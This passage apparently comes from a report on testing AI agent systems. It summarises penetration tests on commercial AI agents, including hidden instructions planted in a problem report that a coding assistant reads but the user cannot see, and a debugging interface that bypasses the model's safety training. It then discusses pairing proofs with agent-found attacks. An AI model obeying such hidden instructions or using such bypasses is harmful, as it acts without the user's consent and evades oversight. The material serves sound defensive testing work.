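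Human testers are particularly useful for questioning developers' assumptions. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research carried out on commercial AI agents in 2025. The developers of one product, an assistant that helped programmers repair software, assumed that a user who asked it to handle a problem report had consented to everything it then did. The testers showed that an attacker could hide instructions in the report where the assistant would read them but the user would not see them. A warehouse supervisor who approves a mission could be in the same position if the approval screen omits part of the text that reaches the planner.

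In the second product, a debugging interface let users run their own code without going through the language model and its safety training. A tester who only tried to persuade the model would have missed it. Both tests are good examples of what people can find, but Eykholt and colleagues did not give the same task to an agent, so the tests do not show that an agent would have missed these weaknesses.

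The methods can also correct one another. If, according to a proof, the gate rejects borrowed tokens, but the agent still moves Cart 1 with Cart 2's token, either the proof's model is wrong or the command bypassed the gate. The engineer can turn the attack into a regression test, correct the model and run the proof again. If the agent finds no such attack, the proof is still better evidence about the gate than the physical test, which is better evidence about what the cart does.
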